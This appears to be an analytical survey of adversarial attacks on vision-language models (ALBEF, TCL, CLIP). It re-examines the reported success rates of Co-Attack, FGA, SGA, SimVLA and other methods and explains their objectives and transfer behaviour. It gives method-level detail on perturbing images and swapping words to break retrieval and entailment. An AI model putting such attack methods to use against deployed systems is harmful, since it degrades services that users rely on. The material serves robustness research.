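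The attacker can change the image, the text or both. In a fused model, the target can be the output of the separate encoders or of the multimodal encoder that combines their outputs. In either case, the attacker can try to move only the summary vector or the full embedding (the whole sequence of vectors), which gives twelve combinations. CLIP has no multimodal encoder, and one of the two versions tested uses a convolutional image encoder without a class token, so Zhang and colleagues attacked only CLIP's summary vectors.

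They used ten steps of PGD with a budget of 2/255 and replaced one word chosen from ten candidates. The table gives their R@1 values for image-to-text retrieval on Flickr30K. CLIP-ViT uses a vision transformer as its image encoder, and CLIP-CNN uses a convolutional network.

| Model and target | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, encoders, summary vector | 10.10 | 48.70 | 64.80 |
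| ALBEF, encoders, full embedding | 7.30 | 59.20 | 66.40 |
| ALBEF, fused output, summary vector | 13.70 | 20.50 | 35.90 |
| ALBEF, fused output, full embedding | 7.70 | 60.00 | 65.70 |
| CLIP-ViT, encoders, summary vector | 19.60 | 56.20 | 64.00 |
| CLIP-CNN, encoders, summary vector | 18.50 | 63.30 | 70.50 |

Changing both the image and the text gives the highest success rate in every row. Changing one word has little effect, partly because an attack on image-to-text retrieval succeeds only if none of the five correct captions ranks first. In text-to-image retrieval, where there is only one correct image, the text attack on ALBEF's encoder summary vector has a success rate of 21.42, compared with 10.10 in image-to-text retrieval.

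For images, attacking the full embedding works better than attacking the summary vector (59.20 against 48.70 at ALBEF's encoder), but for text it works worse (7.30 against 10.10). The image result may arise because ALBEF's multimodal encoder reads all the patch vectors through cross-attention, so an attack on the summary vector alone can leave usable information about the picture in the patches. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work on vision transformers in which replacing the class token with an average over the patches barely affected accuracy or robustness.

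A sentence's summary vector represents the sentence as a whole. Any replacement, even a close synonym, changes the vector at the replaced word, so distance over the full sequence is probably a poor guide to which replacement changes the sentence most.

When Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison, the rule for text held on both ALBEF and TCL, but the rule for images held only on ALBEF. Attacking the text encoder's summary vector again worked better than attacking its full embedding, on ALBEF (11.57% against 8.34%) and on TCL (14.54% against 9.48%). For images, attacking the full embedding again worked better on ALBEF (62.46% against 52.45%), but attacking the summary vector worked better on TCL (77.87% against 45.10%). TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF, so the difference must come from training, and the cross-attention explanation is incomplete at best.

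### Why Co-Attack scores 73.80 in one paper and 93.25 in another

Both figures are for CLIP-ViT, the first from Zhang and colleagues and the second from the re-run by Lu and colleagues. The clean recall explains most of the gap. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reran the attacks in *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* and reported the remaining recall. Before the attacks, CLIP-ViT has an R@1 of 81.5%.

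| Attack on CLIP-ViT | R@1 left (Zheng) | Drop from 81.5 | Zhang's value | Zhang's value ÷ 81.5% | Lu's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 61.8 | 19.7 | 19.60 | 24.0 | 28.34 |
| Image only | 25.6 | 55.9 | 56.20 | 69.0 | 70.92 |
| Both, made separately | 17.2 | 64.3 | 64.00 | 78.5 | 79.75 |
| Co-Attack | 7.3 | 74.2 | 73.80 | 90.6 | 93.25 |

The drops match Zhang's "success rates" to within half a point. They also match for ALBEF, where the text attack lowers R@1 from 95.9% to 85.8%, a drop of 10.1 points, and Zhang's value is 10.10. The same is true of visual grounding, in which the model has to find the part of a picture that a phrase describes. A text attack lowers ALBEF's score on the validation set from 58.44% to 49.17%, and the difference, 9.27 points, appears in Zhang's table. Zhang's retrieval and grounding figures are therefore almost certainly percentage-point drops.

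Lu's figures are percentages of the cases the model got right before the attack. CLIP-ViT got 815 of the 1,000 test images right, and the 93.25% in the last column is 760 out of 815. The other three values in that column are also whole numbers of images divided by 815.

Dividing 73.80 by the clean recall gives 90.6%, which leaves a gap of 2.7 points. Some of the gap may come from images that the model got wrong before the attack but correct afterwards, because they shrink the drop in recall without affecting the ASR. The gap would close if 22 of the 185 images that CLIP-ViT initially got wrong became correct. This is plausible, because the published ASR and recall for one transfer test by Zheng and colleagues imply that 44 of those 185 did. Differences between the two runs, such as the size of the PGD steps, could also contribute.

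The choice of measure matters for comparisons between datasets. On MSCOCO, a larger collection, Co-Attack removed about 97% of CLIP-ViT's clean R@1 (50.98 of 52.42 percentage points), and Lu's ASR is 97.98%. Zhang's value is only 50.98, which looks much weaker than 73.80.

Measuring drops as shares of clean recall instead of in points can also change comparisons between models. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear difference in robustness between ALBEF and CLIP-ViT, whose image encoders share an architecture. When the attacker changes the image and targets the encoder's summary vector, recall falls by fairly similar amounts, 48.70 points for ALBEF and 56.20 for CLIP-ViT. As shares of clean recall, the drops are 50.8% and 69.0%, which makes CLIP-ViT look considerably more vulnerable.

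Some results cannot be reconciled this way. For image and text changes made separately on MSCOCO, Zhang's drop is 88.4% of CLIP-ViT's clean recall, while Lu's success rate is 68.52%. On Flickr30K, attacking ALBEF's full fused embedding through the image gives a drop of 60.00 points in the original but a success rate of only 35.97% in the re-run.

### Whether separate changes reinforce each other

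We now compare the combined results with the independence baseline. All the figures below are for changes made separately and aimed at the encoders' summary vectors.

| Model | Figures used | Text | Image | Both | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | Zhang, as printed | 10.10 | 48.70 | 64.80 | 53.9 | +10.9 |
| ALBEF | Zhang, ÷ clean recall | 10.5 | 50.8 | 67.6 | 56.0 | +11.6 |
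| ALBEF | Lu | 11.57 | 52.45 | 65.69 | 58.0 | +7.7 |
| CLIP-ViT | Zhang, as printed | 19.60 | 56.20 | 64.00 | 64.8 | −0.8 |
| CLIP-ViT | Zhang, ÷ clean recall | 24.0 | 69.0 | 78.5 | 76.4 | +2.1 |
| CLIP-ViT | Lu | 28.34 | 70.92 | 79.75 | 79.2 | +0.6 |

The printed figures for CLIP-ViT, which would suggest a small shortfall, aren't success rates. The other two rows show small surpluses. The sampling error on the combined rate is about 1.4 points, so there is no good evidence here that the image and text perturbations reinforce or conflict with each other.

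ALBEF's surplus is too large to be chance, and it can't all come from the two attacks succeeding on different images. In Lu's data, the text attack breaks 111 of ALBEF's 959 correct retrievals and the image attack breaks 503, which would total 614 if none overlapped. The combined attack breaks 630, so at least 16 retrievals fail only when both the image and the text are changed. A likely reason is that partial damage adds up. The altered image may leave a correct caption barely in first place, and replacing one word is then enough to push it down.

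### How two changes can cancel out

Entailment gives the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues report these values for ALBEF on SNLI-VE, an entailment dataset built on Flickr30K photographs, using only pairs in which the image supports the sentence.

| Target | Text only | Image only | Both | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders, summary vector | 26.65 | 25.52 | 38.99 | 45.4 | −6.4 |
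| Encoders, full embedding | 20.74 | 31.78 | 39.53 | 45.9 | −6.4 |
| Fused output, summary vector | 34.36 | 39.51 | 50.90 | 60.3 | −9.4 |
| Fused output, full embedding | 33.17 | 42.28 | 52.72 | 61.4 | −8.7 |

The fused output is the better target for entailment but has no clear advantage in retrieval. ALBEF predicts entailment from the fused summary vector alone, while for retrieval it uses the separate encoder outputs to shortlist captions and images.

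All four combined values fall below the baseline, as do TCL's, by 4 to 9 points. If these values are also drops in accuracy, converting them would raise all the rates, but ALBEF's shortfalls would remain at a clean accuracy of 80%. The shortfalls could mean that both attacks tend to work on the same easy pairs, or that the changes sometimes cancel each other out.

To see how that can happen, think of each change as an arrow that shows how far and in which direction it moves the fused features. Suppose the image change has length 4 and the text change has length 3. If they point the same way, the features move 7 units. At right angles they move 5, and in opposite directions only 1. In this example, the text change makes the attack weaker than the image change alone whenever the angle between them is more than about 112 degrees. (The fused encoder isn't linear, so real displacements don't add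 up this neatly.)

Zhang and colleagues measured these angles on SNLI-VE. When they made the two changes separately, the angles ranged from 0 to 180 degrees. Neither change takes the other into account, so they can point in opposite directions.

### Co-Attack's two steps

Co-Attack fixes the text first and then optimises the image against it. Write v for the image, t for the text, primes for the altered versions, and m(v, t) for the fused features. In a fused model, the attacker first looks for the one-word replacement that moves those features furthest while the image is still clean:

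t′ = the allowed text that maximises ‖m(v, t′) − m(v, t)‖.

PGD then changes the image to maximise

D(m(v′, t′), m(v, t′)) + α · D(m(v′, t′), m(v, t)),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The first term measures how much the image change adds once the altered text is in place. The second measures how far the altered pair as a whole has moved from the clean pair. An image change that undid the effect of the text change would score badly on the second term, so PGD steers away from it. After this procedure, most of the measured angles were below 90 degrees.

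CLIP has no fused features. With e for the output of the relevant encoder, the image step there maximises

D(e(v′), e(v)) + α · D(e(v′), e(t′)).

The clean image and its caption start close together and the attacker wants to separate them, so a larger angle between the two changes is better here.

Zhang and colleagues set α to 3 in both cases. When they tried values from 0 to 5, the attack was stronger with the second term than without it, and values of 1 or more worked about equally well.

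### How much coordination helps

The entailment results show both the conflict and the remedy:

| Model | Image only | Both, uncoordinated | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 77.30 | 70.57 | 79.27 |
| TCL | 72.47 | 66.46 | 76.43 |

On ALBEF, adding an uncoordinated text change to the image attack lowers the success rate by 6.7 points. Co-Attack's success rate is 2.0 points higher than that of the image attack alone. The dataset has nearly 6,000 pairs of this kind, so the gain is probably real, but it is modest for an attack that can also rewrite part of the sentence.

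These three attacks target the model's output scores, because Zhang and colleagues switched from features to scores for tasks with a fixed list of answers. The example therefore shows a conflict between two output attacks rather than two feature attacks. The switch probably also explains why the uncoordinated attack reaches 70.57 here but only 52.72 when it targets the full fused embedding.

*CoGA* gives an example of a successful coordinated attack on this task. The attack replaces "walking" with "wandering" in the caption "men in suits are walking in a park" and slightly alters the image, and the prediction changes from entailment to contradiction.

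In retrieval, the benefit depends heavily on the model. The following values are percentage-point drops in image-to-text R@1. The stronger image attack also uses five scaled copies of the image.

| Model and dataset | Image only, PGD | Image only, scaled copies | Both, uncoordinated | Co-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT, Flickr30K | 56.20 | 58.90 | 64.00 | 73.80 |
| ALBEF, Flickr30K | 66.10 | 70.20 | 65.70 | 70.60 |
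| ALBEF, MSCOCO | 54.30 | 58.08 | 60.54 | 58.84 |

Co-Attack is clearly ahead on CLIP-ViT. On ALBEF, it beats the better image-only attack by 0.4 points on Flickr30K but does worse than uncoordinated changes on MSCOCO, so Zhang and colleagues' statement that it outperforms all the baselines is too strong. Adding scaled copies to Co-Attack raises its scores on ALBEF to 72.20 on Flickr30K and 65.90 on MSCOCO. These scores beat every baseline, but the lead over the image-only attack with the same copies is only two points on Flickr30K.

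Lu and colleagues also broke Co-Attack down by input. Changing only the image with Co-Attack's objective succeeds on 87.73% of CLIP-ViT's correct retrievals, compared with 70.92% for the ordinary image attack. Changing the caption as well raises the success rate to 93.25%. On ALBEF, adding the caption change raises it from 75.50% to 77.16%. Most of Co-Attack's success thus comes from a better image change, and the altered text contributes little directly.

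The choice of target can matter as much as coordination. On TCL, uncoordinated changes aimed at the encoders' summary vectors succeed 84.72% of the time, compared with 77.94% for Co-Attack aimed at the fused output. Uncoordinated changes aimed at the full fused embedding succeed 61.96% of the time. When Zheng and colleagues aimed both methods at ALBEF's encoders, coordination made little difference, with Co-Attack leaving an R@1 of 32.5% and the uncoordinated attack 31.6%.

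### Steering the image with text features

Co-Attack mainly pushes features away from where they started. Zheng and colleagues argue that it is better to give the image somewhere to go. In their Feature Guidance Attack (FGA), the attacker takes a set of guiding vectors, for instance the embeddings of many captions, and marks the ones that match the image. With ω for the guiding vectors, PGD maximises

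L = −average over matching captions y of ln[ exp(e(v′) · ω_y) ÷ Σⱼ exp(e(v′) · ωⱼ) ].

The fraction is the probability the model would assign to caption y if it had to choose among all the captions. Raising L lowers the probability of the correct captions.

A small example shows where the image embedding goes. Suppose there are three captions, about a dog, a wolf and a car, and the photograph shows a dog. If the dot products with the image are 5, 4 and 1, the probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The gradient with respect to the image embedding is then

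−0.28 ω_dog + 0.27 ω_wolf + 0.01 ω_car.

The image moves away from "dog" and almost entirely towards "wolf", the nearest wrong caption. Zheng and colleagues call this the principle of proximity. They checked it by having CLIP sort the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. After the attack, CLIP usually assigned an image to the category it had ranked second for the clean version.

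FGA-T attacks both inputs. It first replaces a word using BERT-Attack, then runs FGA on the image with the new text in place, the same order as in Co-Attack. The paper treats the image as the main route of attack because noise usually leaves an image's meaning intact, gradients are available for it, and attackers can rarely edit what a user types.

With a budget of 2/255 and ten steps, the retrieval results are much stronger than Co-Attack's. The table shows image-to-text R@1 on Flickr30K after the attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

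| Attack | Inputs changed | CLIP-ViT | ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.5 | 95.9 |
| Pushing the image from its original features | Image | 25.6 | 47.4 |
| Co-Attack, aimed at the encoders | Both | 7.3 | 32.5 |
| FGA, one step | Image | 27.5 | 38.0 |
| FGA, ten steps | Image | 0.0 | 0.7 |

FGA therefore disables retrieval without changing the text. However, it has an advantage over Co-Attack because its guiding vectors are the embeddings of every caption in the test set, including all the correct ones, while Co-Attack works from a single image-text pair. For CLIP, the similarities in the FGA loss are the same scores the model uses for ranking, so FGA effectively attacks the output.

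Zheng and colleagues also tried making the guiding vectors from category names instead of the real captions, using sentences such as "There is a dog in this photo." FGA lowers CLIP-ViT's R@1 to 11.5% with the 1,000 category names of the ImageNet dataset and to 16.6% with 80 names from MSCOCO. The plain image attack lowers it only to 25.6%, so steering towards text features helps even without the real captions. Co-Attack lowers it further, to 7.3%, but also changes the caption.

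For tasks that depend on the fused features, the guiding vectors are the weights of the model's final classification layer, with one vector per answer. This makes the loss essentially the standard classification loss. The table shows the accuracy that remains after the attack. In the visual reasoning task, the BEiT3 model judges a sentence about two images. The other tasks use ALBEF.

| Task | Clean | Text only | FGA (image) | Co-Attack (both) | FGA-T (both) |
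|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 79.91 | 55.09 | 5.66 | 19.36 | 2.78 |
| Question answering | 75.83 | 45.47 | 48.70 | 36.91 | 35.46 |
| Visual grounding | 58.44 | 49.17 | 36.54 | 36.61 | 34.11 |
| Visual reasoning | 83.54 | 69.59 | 0.93 | 54.77 | 0.52 |

FGA-T is the strongest attack on all four tasks. Its lead over Co-Attack is very large on visual reasoning but only 1.5 points on question answering. The comparison also favours FGA-T, because FGA uses the answer labels while Co-Attack here pushes features away from their original position. This difference must explain some of the advantage on entailment and visual reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues attacked output scores instead of features, their image-only attack did far better.

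Changing the text adds much to FGA only in question answering, where it lowers accuracy by another 13 points. Replacing a single word lowers accuracy on that task more than FGA's changes to the image do. On the other tasks, changing the text adds between 0.4 and 2.9 points, and in retrieval there is almost no room for a further drop. A version of FGA-T designed to transfer between models succeeds on 99.39% of CLIP-ViT's correct retrievals, compared with 93.25% for Co-Attack, but image-only FGA had already reduced R@1 to zero.

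Most of this doesn't require a budget as large as 2/255. On BEiT3, ten steps at 1/255 cut image-to-text R@1 from 96.3% to 1.0%, and ten steps at half that budget cut it to 20.3%. A single step at 16/255 cuts it to 15.2%. With a good objective and several steps, white-box retrieval attacks can succeed almost every time by changing only the image, at budgets where Co-Attack still benefits from changing the text.

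## Transfer experiments: built on one model, tried on another

An image attack that nearly always succeeds when built with the target's weights may hardly work when built on a surrogate model. Lu and colleagues were the first to test this systematically for VLMs. They used each of their four models as both surrogate and target, with an image budget of 2/255 and one replaced word. The table gives their success rates for image-to-text R@1 on Flickr30K when the attacker changes only the image or only the text.

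| Target | Image, built on the target | Image, built on another model | Text, built on the target | Text, built on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 52.45 | 2.09–6.15 | 11.57 | 8.86–11.89 |
| TCL | 77.87 | 3.06–4.85 | 14.54 | 11.80–12.64 |
| CLIP-ViT | 70.92 | 1.10–8.96 | 28.34 | 27.12–29.69 |
| CLIP-CNN | 86.46 | 5.36–10.34 | 30.40 | 30.40–33.46 |

Perturbed images built on ALBEF hardly affect TCL, and the reverse is also true, even though the two models share an architecture. White-box success rates for images are therefore much higher than an attacker without access to the target model could achieve with the same method.

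Word substitutions work almost as well on other models as on the model used to build them. CLIP-ViT fails slightly more often on captions altered with ALBEF's or TCL's features than on those altered with its own. The pixel changes seem to exploit details of one model's features, while the word changes would reduce any model's accuracy.

A likely reason is that the caption has lost an important word. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, tested two defences in which the defender knows exactly which word the attacker changed. One defence deletes that word and the other replaces it with a random string. For altered pairs built on ALBEF with Lu's method and tried on CLIP-ViT, the success rate fell only from 32.39% to 30.31% with one defence and 27.85% with the other. If the replacement word itself were confusing the model, removing it should have helped much more. (Whether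 the new caption still describes the picture is a separate matter.)

Some of the image-only successes may come from resizing rather than the attack. Lu and colleagues shrink images built on ALBEF or TCL from 384 to 224 pixels a side before trying them on CLIP. Images built on ALBEF break 7–9% of CLIP-ViT's correct retrievals, whichever of four sets of features the attacker targets, but images built on CLIP-CNN, which need no resizing, break only 1.10%. It would be surprising if ALBEF were a much better surrogate for CLIP-ViT than CLIP-CNN, which is another version of CLIP. Resizing unaltered images in the same way would show how much of the 7–9% comes from resizing alone.

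### Why an altered image matches a caption again

Co-Attack optimises each image against only one of its five captions. Lu and colleagues suspected that the image moves away from that caption while staying fairly close to the other four. They counted how many of the images that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF still matched one of those other four captions on a different model.

| Attack on ALBEF | No caption matches on ALBEF | Another caption matches on TCL | On CLIP-ViT | On CLIP-CNN |
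|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text, separately | 74.60 | 46.78 | 41.69 | 41.82 |
| Co-Attack | 80.60 | 50.50 | 40.82 | 42.93 |
| SGA | 97.20 | 28.91 | 34.67 | 38.58 |

The last three columns are shares of the images in the first column. With Co-Attack, about half of the images that had completely fooled ALBEF matched another of their captions on TCL.

The rankings on ALBEF fit this explanation. After Co-Attack, the caption pushed furthest down typically ranked around 2,400th, while the least affected caption of the same image ranked around 600th. Both ranks are low enough for the attack to succeed on ALBEF. On another model with a slightly different feature space, the least affected caption is most likely to rank near the top again.

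Of the images that Co-Attack separated from their chosen captions on ALBEF, 40.51% also failed to match those captions on TCL, although Co-Attack's overall success rate on TCL is 15.21%. This comparison probably exaggerates the problem because, if "matching" means ranking first, a caption can lose first place to another correct caption without any attack.

The other captions can't explain every failure either. With SGA, Lu and colleagues' attack, 28.91% of the fully separated images matched another caption on TCL, but more than half of the transferred attacks failed. Many of the images in those failed attacks must still have matched the original caption.

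### How SGA works

The Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) uses all of an image's captions and several sizes of the image. It has three steps, in which v is the image, t₁ to t₅ are its captions, e is the output of the relevant encoder, and primes mark altered versions.

1. In each caption, the attacker replaces the word that moves the caption furthest from the clean image, choosing tᵢ′ to minimise cos(e(tᵢ′), e(v)).
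2. PGD then changes the image to minimise

   Σᵢ Σₛ cos(e(tᵢ′), e(g(v′, s))),

   where g resizes the image by a factor s of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5. The attack also adds random noise to the resized copies. The sum covers every pairing of a caption with a size, so the image has to move away from all five captions and keep its distance when resized.
3. The attacker returns to the original caption t and chooses a new one-word replacement that minimises cos(e(t′), e(v′)), this time against the altered image.

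SGA attacks built on ALBEF succeed against TCL 45.42% of the time, three times as often as Co-Attack. The resized images contribute about twice as much to this rate as the additional captions, even though the failure analysis concerns only captions. The rate fell to 40.04% when Lu and colleagues used one additional caption instead of five but kept all the image sizes, and to 34.04% when they kept the captions but used only the original image size.

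Standard techniques for making image attacks transfer helped much less. Adding momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to the next PGD step, raised Co-Attack's success rate on TCL from 15.21% to 25.40% but lowered its white-box rate on ALBEF from 77.16% to 64.86%. Adding momentum to the separate image and text attacks lowered their white-box and transfer rates.

### Which input does the work

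The next table breaks down the Flickr30K results for every pair of different models. All figures are success rates for image-to-text R@1.

| Surrogate → target | Image only | Text only | Both, separately | Co-Attack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 3.06 | 12.64 | 17.60 | 15.21 | 45.42 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 8.96 | 29.33 | 31.17 | 23.60 | 33.38 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-CNN | 10.34 | 32.69 | 32.82 | 25.12 | 34.93 |
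| TCL → ALBEF | 6.15 | 11.89 | 20.13 | 23.15 | 48.91 |
| TCL → CLIP-ViT | 7.48 | 29.69 | 31.29 | 27.85 | 33.87 |
| TCL → CLIP-CNN | 10.34 | 33.46 | 33.33 | 30.74 | 37.74 |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 2.50 | 9.59 | 9.59 | 10.57 | 13.40 |
| CLIP-ViT → TCL | 4.85 | 11.80 | 11.38 | 11.94 | 16.23 |
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 5.36 | 30.40 | 30.78 | 32.52 | 38.76 |
| CLIP-CNN → ALBEF | 2.09 | 8.86 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 11.42 |
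| CLIP-CNN → TCL | 4.00 | 12.33 | 12.64 | 13.10 | 14.91 |
| CLIP-CNN → CLIP-ViT | 1.10 | 27.12 | 28.34 | 28.79 | 31.24 |

Between dissimilar models, the changed word accounts for most of the attack's success. From ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, replacing one word succeeds 29.33% of the time, and the full SGA attack, which also perturbs the image, adds only four percentage points. Between ALBEF and TCL, SGA succeeds about four times as often as the text-only attack, so perturbing the image matters a great deal there.

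Lu and colleagues' results don't support their claim that changing both inputs is "consistently more effective" than changing either one. When the attacker makes the image and text changes separately, changing only the text ties with changing both in one of the twelve rows above and beats it in three. Text alone also does better in two of the twelve corresponding text-to-image comparisons. The image-to-text wins amount to between one and four images out of roughly 800 to 950, so they aren't evidence that altering the image weakens the attack, but they do suggest that altering it is nearly useless in those cases.

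For image-to-text retrieval on MSCOCO, attacking the text alone works better than the separate combination in all six transfers to a version of CLIP, by 0.3 to 1.4 points, and worse in all six transfers to ALBEF or TCL, by 3.1 to 8.5 points. When Ren and colleagues reran the attacks, the combination did better in five of the six transfers to CLIP, but by at most 1.3 points. In both sets of results, altering the image as well makes almost no difference against CLIP.

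Text alone also beats Co-Attack in five of the twelve rows, including all four transfers from ALBEF or TCL to CLIP. Co-Attack seems to do worse because it chooses a poor word, not because its image and text changes conflict. From ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, Co-Attack's caption paired with the clean image succeeds only 20.98% of the time, compared with 29.33% for the ordinary text attack. Ren and colleagues' rerun gives Co-Attack 29.57% on this transfer instead of 23.60%, which removes the deficit. Comparisons that use the older figure overstate newer attacks' advantage over Co-Attack by about six points.

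Lu and colleagues also ran SGA on one input at a time, which allows a comparison with the independence baseline.

| Surrogate → target | SGA, image only | SGA, text only | SGA, both | Independence baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 21.18 | 12.64 | 45.42 | 31.1 | +14.3 |
| TCL → ALBEF | 27.11 | 10.84 | 48.91 | 35.0 | +13.9 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 10.92 | 27.24 | 33.38 | 35.2 | −1.8 |
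| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 11.24 | 29.89 | 38.76 | 37.8 | +1.0 |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 3.86 | 8.13 | 13.40 | 11.7 | +1.7 |

Image and text changes reinforce each other strongly in transfers between ALBEF and TCL. The separate image and text attacks together break at most 33.8% of TCL's correct retrievals, assuming they never succeed on the same one, while SGA, which changes both inputs, breaks 45.42%. At least 11% of the retrievals therefore fail only when both inputs change. Some of this may come from SGA's last step, which tailors the caption to the altered image. In transfers involving CLIP, the combined rates stay within two points of the baseline, so there is little sign of reinforcement.

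Lu and colleagues observe that attacks transfer better from ALBEF and TCL to CLIP than in the opposite direction. Much of this difference comes from the target model. CLIP loses about 30% of its correct retrievals when an attacker changes one word, whichever model was used to choose the word, while ALBEF and TCL lose about 9–15%.

Results on grounding also fit the view that the altered word accounts for most of the attacks' effect. Lu and colleagues changed only the image. Images that SGA built for retrieval on ALBEF lowered the same model's grounding accuracy on the validation set from 58.46% to 53.55%. Ren and colleagues instead transferred altered image-text pairs from CLIP to ALBEF and counted a success when the region ALBEF selected changed substantially. SGA and two of its successors succeeded between 54.6% and 55.2% of the time, whichever version of CLIP they used. The two measures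 are not directly comparable, but such similar success rates from different image attacks are what one would expect if the altered text were responsible.

SGA has a modest effect on image captioning, where there is no input caption to alter. SGA images built on ALBEF lowered the captioning model BLIP's score on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, from 133.3 to 116.0. Co-Attack lowered the score to 125.5.

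### Newer attacks on the same models

Most work since SGA tries to keep the altered inputs from fitting the surrogate too closely. The Local Shuffle and Sample-based Attack (LSSA), from Liu, Zhou and He's *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025), does this by computing gradients on partly shuffled images. It picks a block half as high and half as wide as the image, cuts it into four pieces and rearranges them at random. It repeats this 20 times at each step and averages the gradients, so a change to the pixels has to work for many slightly different arrangements of the scene.

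Shuffling one block of the image raised the success rate of attacks built on ALBEF and tried on TCL from 44.68% to 56.16%, while the white-box rate on ALBEF fell only from 97.24% to 96.45%. Shuffling the whole image gave less transfer than shuffling one block and lowered the white-box rate to 91.97%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to retrieval's dependence on where things are in the picture.

LSSA also changes how the attacker chooses the word. The altered caption must be far from the original image and from 20 random neighbours of the altered image, whereas SGA's last step considers only the altered image. With this addition, the success rate on TCL reaches 59.43%. For attacks built on ALBEF and tried on CLIP-ViT, it is 36.32%, only three points above SGA's.

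Ren and colleagues argue that these attacks have become needlessly complicated. Their Simple Vision-Language Attack (SimVLA) drops SGA's third step and changes the other two. Earlier attacks choose which word to replace using only the caption, while SimVLA also uses the image. It masks each word in turn, compares the masked caption with the image's embedding, averaged over four noisy copies, and replaces the word whose masking leaves the caption least similar to the image. Before optimising the image, it removes the word least relevant to the image from each altered caption. For example, it could remove "owner" from a caption about a dog playing with a ball under its owner's guidance if the owner isn't visible.

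The next table gives image-to-text success rates on Flickr30K, all with one replaced word and an image budget of 2/255. All the figures except LSSA's come from Ren and colleagues' rerun. The table includes two other successors to SGA. DRA (Diverse Region Attack) samples varied images from the region between the original image and the altered versions produced during the attack. SA-AET (Semantically Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle) extends this by sampling from triangles formed by the clean, previous and current images.

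| Attack | ALBEF → TCL | ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.75 | 29.20 | 9.18 | 30.40 |
| SGA (2023) | 45.84 | 32.39 | 12.41 | 38.44 |
| DRA (2024) | 48.16 | 36.69 | 13.24 | 44.19 |
| SA-AET (2025) | 54.69 | 37.81 | 13.87 | 45.85 |
| LSSA (2025) | 59.43 | 36.32 | 16.89 | 48.28 |
| SimVLA (2026) | 63.65 | 52.52 | 22.00 | 55.56 |

Before SimVLA, transfer between unlike models improved slowly. When attacks are built on ALBEF and tried on CLIP-ViT, SA-AET and LSSA succeed only seven to nine percentage points more often than replacing a single word. SimVLA's success rate is almost 15 points higher than SA-AET's, and according to Ren and colleagues it takes about a third of the time.

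The comparison changes both inputs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from SimVLA's images and how much from its captions. Choosing the word most closely tied to the picture could account for much of the gain, but that word is also more likely to name something visible, and replacing it would mean the caption no longer fits the picture. SimVLA also differs from the older attacks in its image optimiser, which is designed to find changes that still work when the model's features shift a little.

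There is good evidence that fitting the surrogate better can make transfer worse. When Ren and colleagues removed the third step from SGA, the altered images and captions were slightly closer together on ALBEF, meaning a weaker white-box attack, but the success rate on CLIP-ViT rose from 32.39% to 35.71%. Liu and colleagues likewise found that building the image from the original caption worked better on TCL than using the altered one. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, however, adding another round of image and text changes raised the ALBEF-to-TCL success rate from 45.42% to 48.37%. Closer fitting may still help transfer when the target is as similar to the surrogate as TCL is to ALBEF.

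*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) addresses the same problem with DeBias-Attack, which uses a reference gradient to correct for the surrogate's biases. On MSCOCO, DeBias-Attack examples built on ALBEF succeed against CLIP-ViT in 83.90% or 86.33% of retrievals, depending on the direction of retrieval. DRA reaches 69.02% and 75.59% in the same comparison, but Ren and colleagues obtained only 59.79% and 67.27% for DRA with the same two models and dataset. From ALBEF to TCL, the two sets of DRA results differ by more than 20 points. The experimental settings probably differ, so DeBias-Attack's results can't be compared directly with SimVLA's 71.12% and 76.38%. Its lead of 11 to 15 points over DRA is more informative because both methods were tested in the same comparison.

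*A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) presents 2S-GDA, an attack that combines several sources of diversity and that researchers can use alone or add to existing attacks. The paper compares it with SGA, DRA and SA-AET on the same four models.

### Larger image budgets

The replaced word's dominance depends on a tight limit on how much the attacker may change the image. Ren and colleagues repeated the transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT with looser limits, again measuring image-to-text R@1 on Flickr30K.

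| Attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39 | 42.94 | 46.99 |
| DRA | 36.69 | 44.79 | 57.06 |
| SA-AET | 37.81 | 55.21 | 71.25 |
| SimVLA | 52.52 | 63.31 | 72.15 |

Raising the image budget from 2/255 to 16/255, with nothing else changed, increases SA-AET's lead over the text-only attack from less than nine points to 42. That effect is far larger than most of the differences between methods. The larger budget also cuts SimVLA's lead over SA-AET from 14.7 points to 0.9, so SimVLA's changes seem to help most when the attacker can change the image only slightly.

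The weak image results from 2023 therefore don't rule out the transfer of image attacks between unlike models, because they cover only changes of at most 2 levels per pixel value, made with the methods of the time. A change of 16 levels is easier to see, particularly in smooth areas such as sky.

### One perturbation for many images

All the attacks so far optimise a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to any image, so they run the compute-intensive optimisation only once. Such a pattern is harder to find because it has to work on images the attacker has never seen as well as on another model.

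*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes HRA, a universal attack. To keep the pattern from overfitting to the surrogate and its training pictures, HRA uses past and likely future update directions as well as the current gradient. It also attacks the text, using a hierarchical ranking of word importance. The paper reports better transfer than other universal attacks, including from grounding on one dataset to retrieval on Flickr30K.

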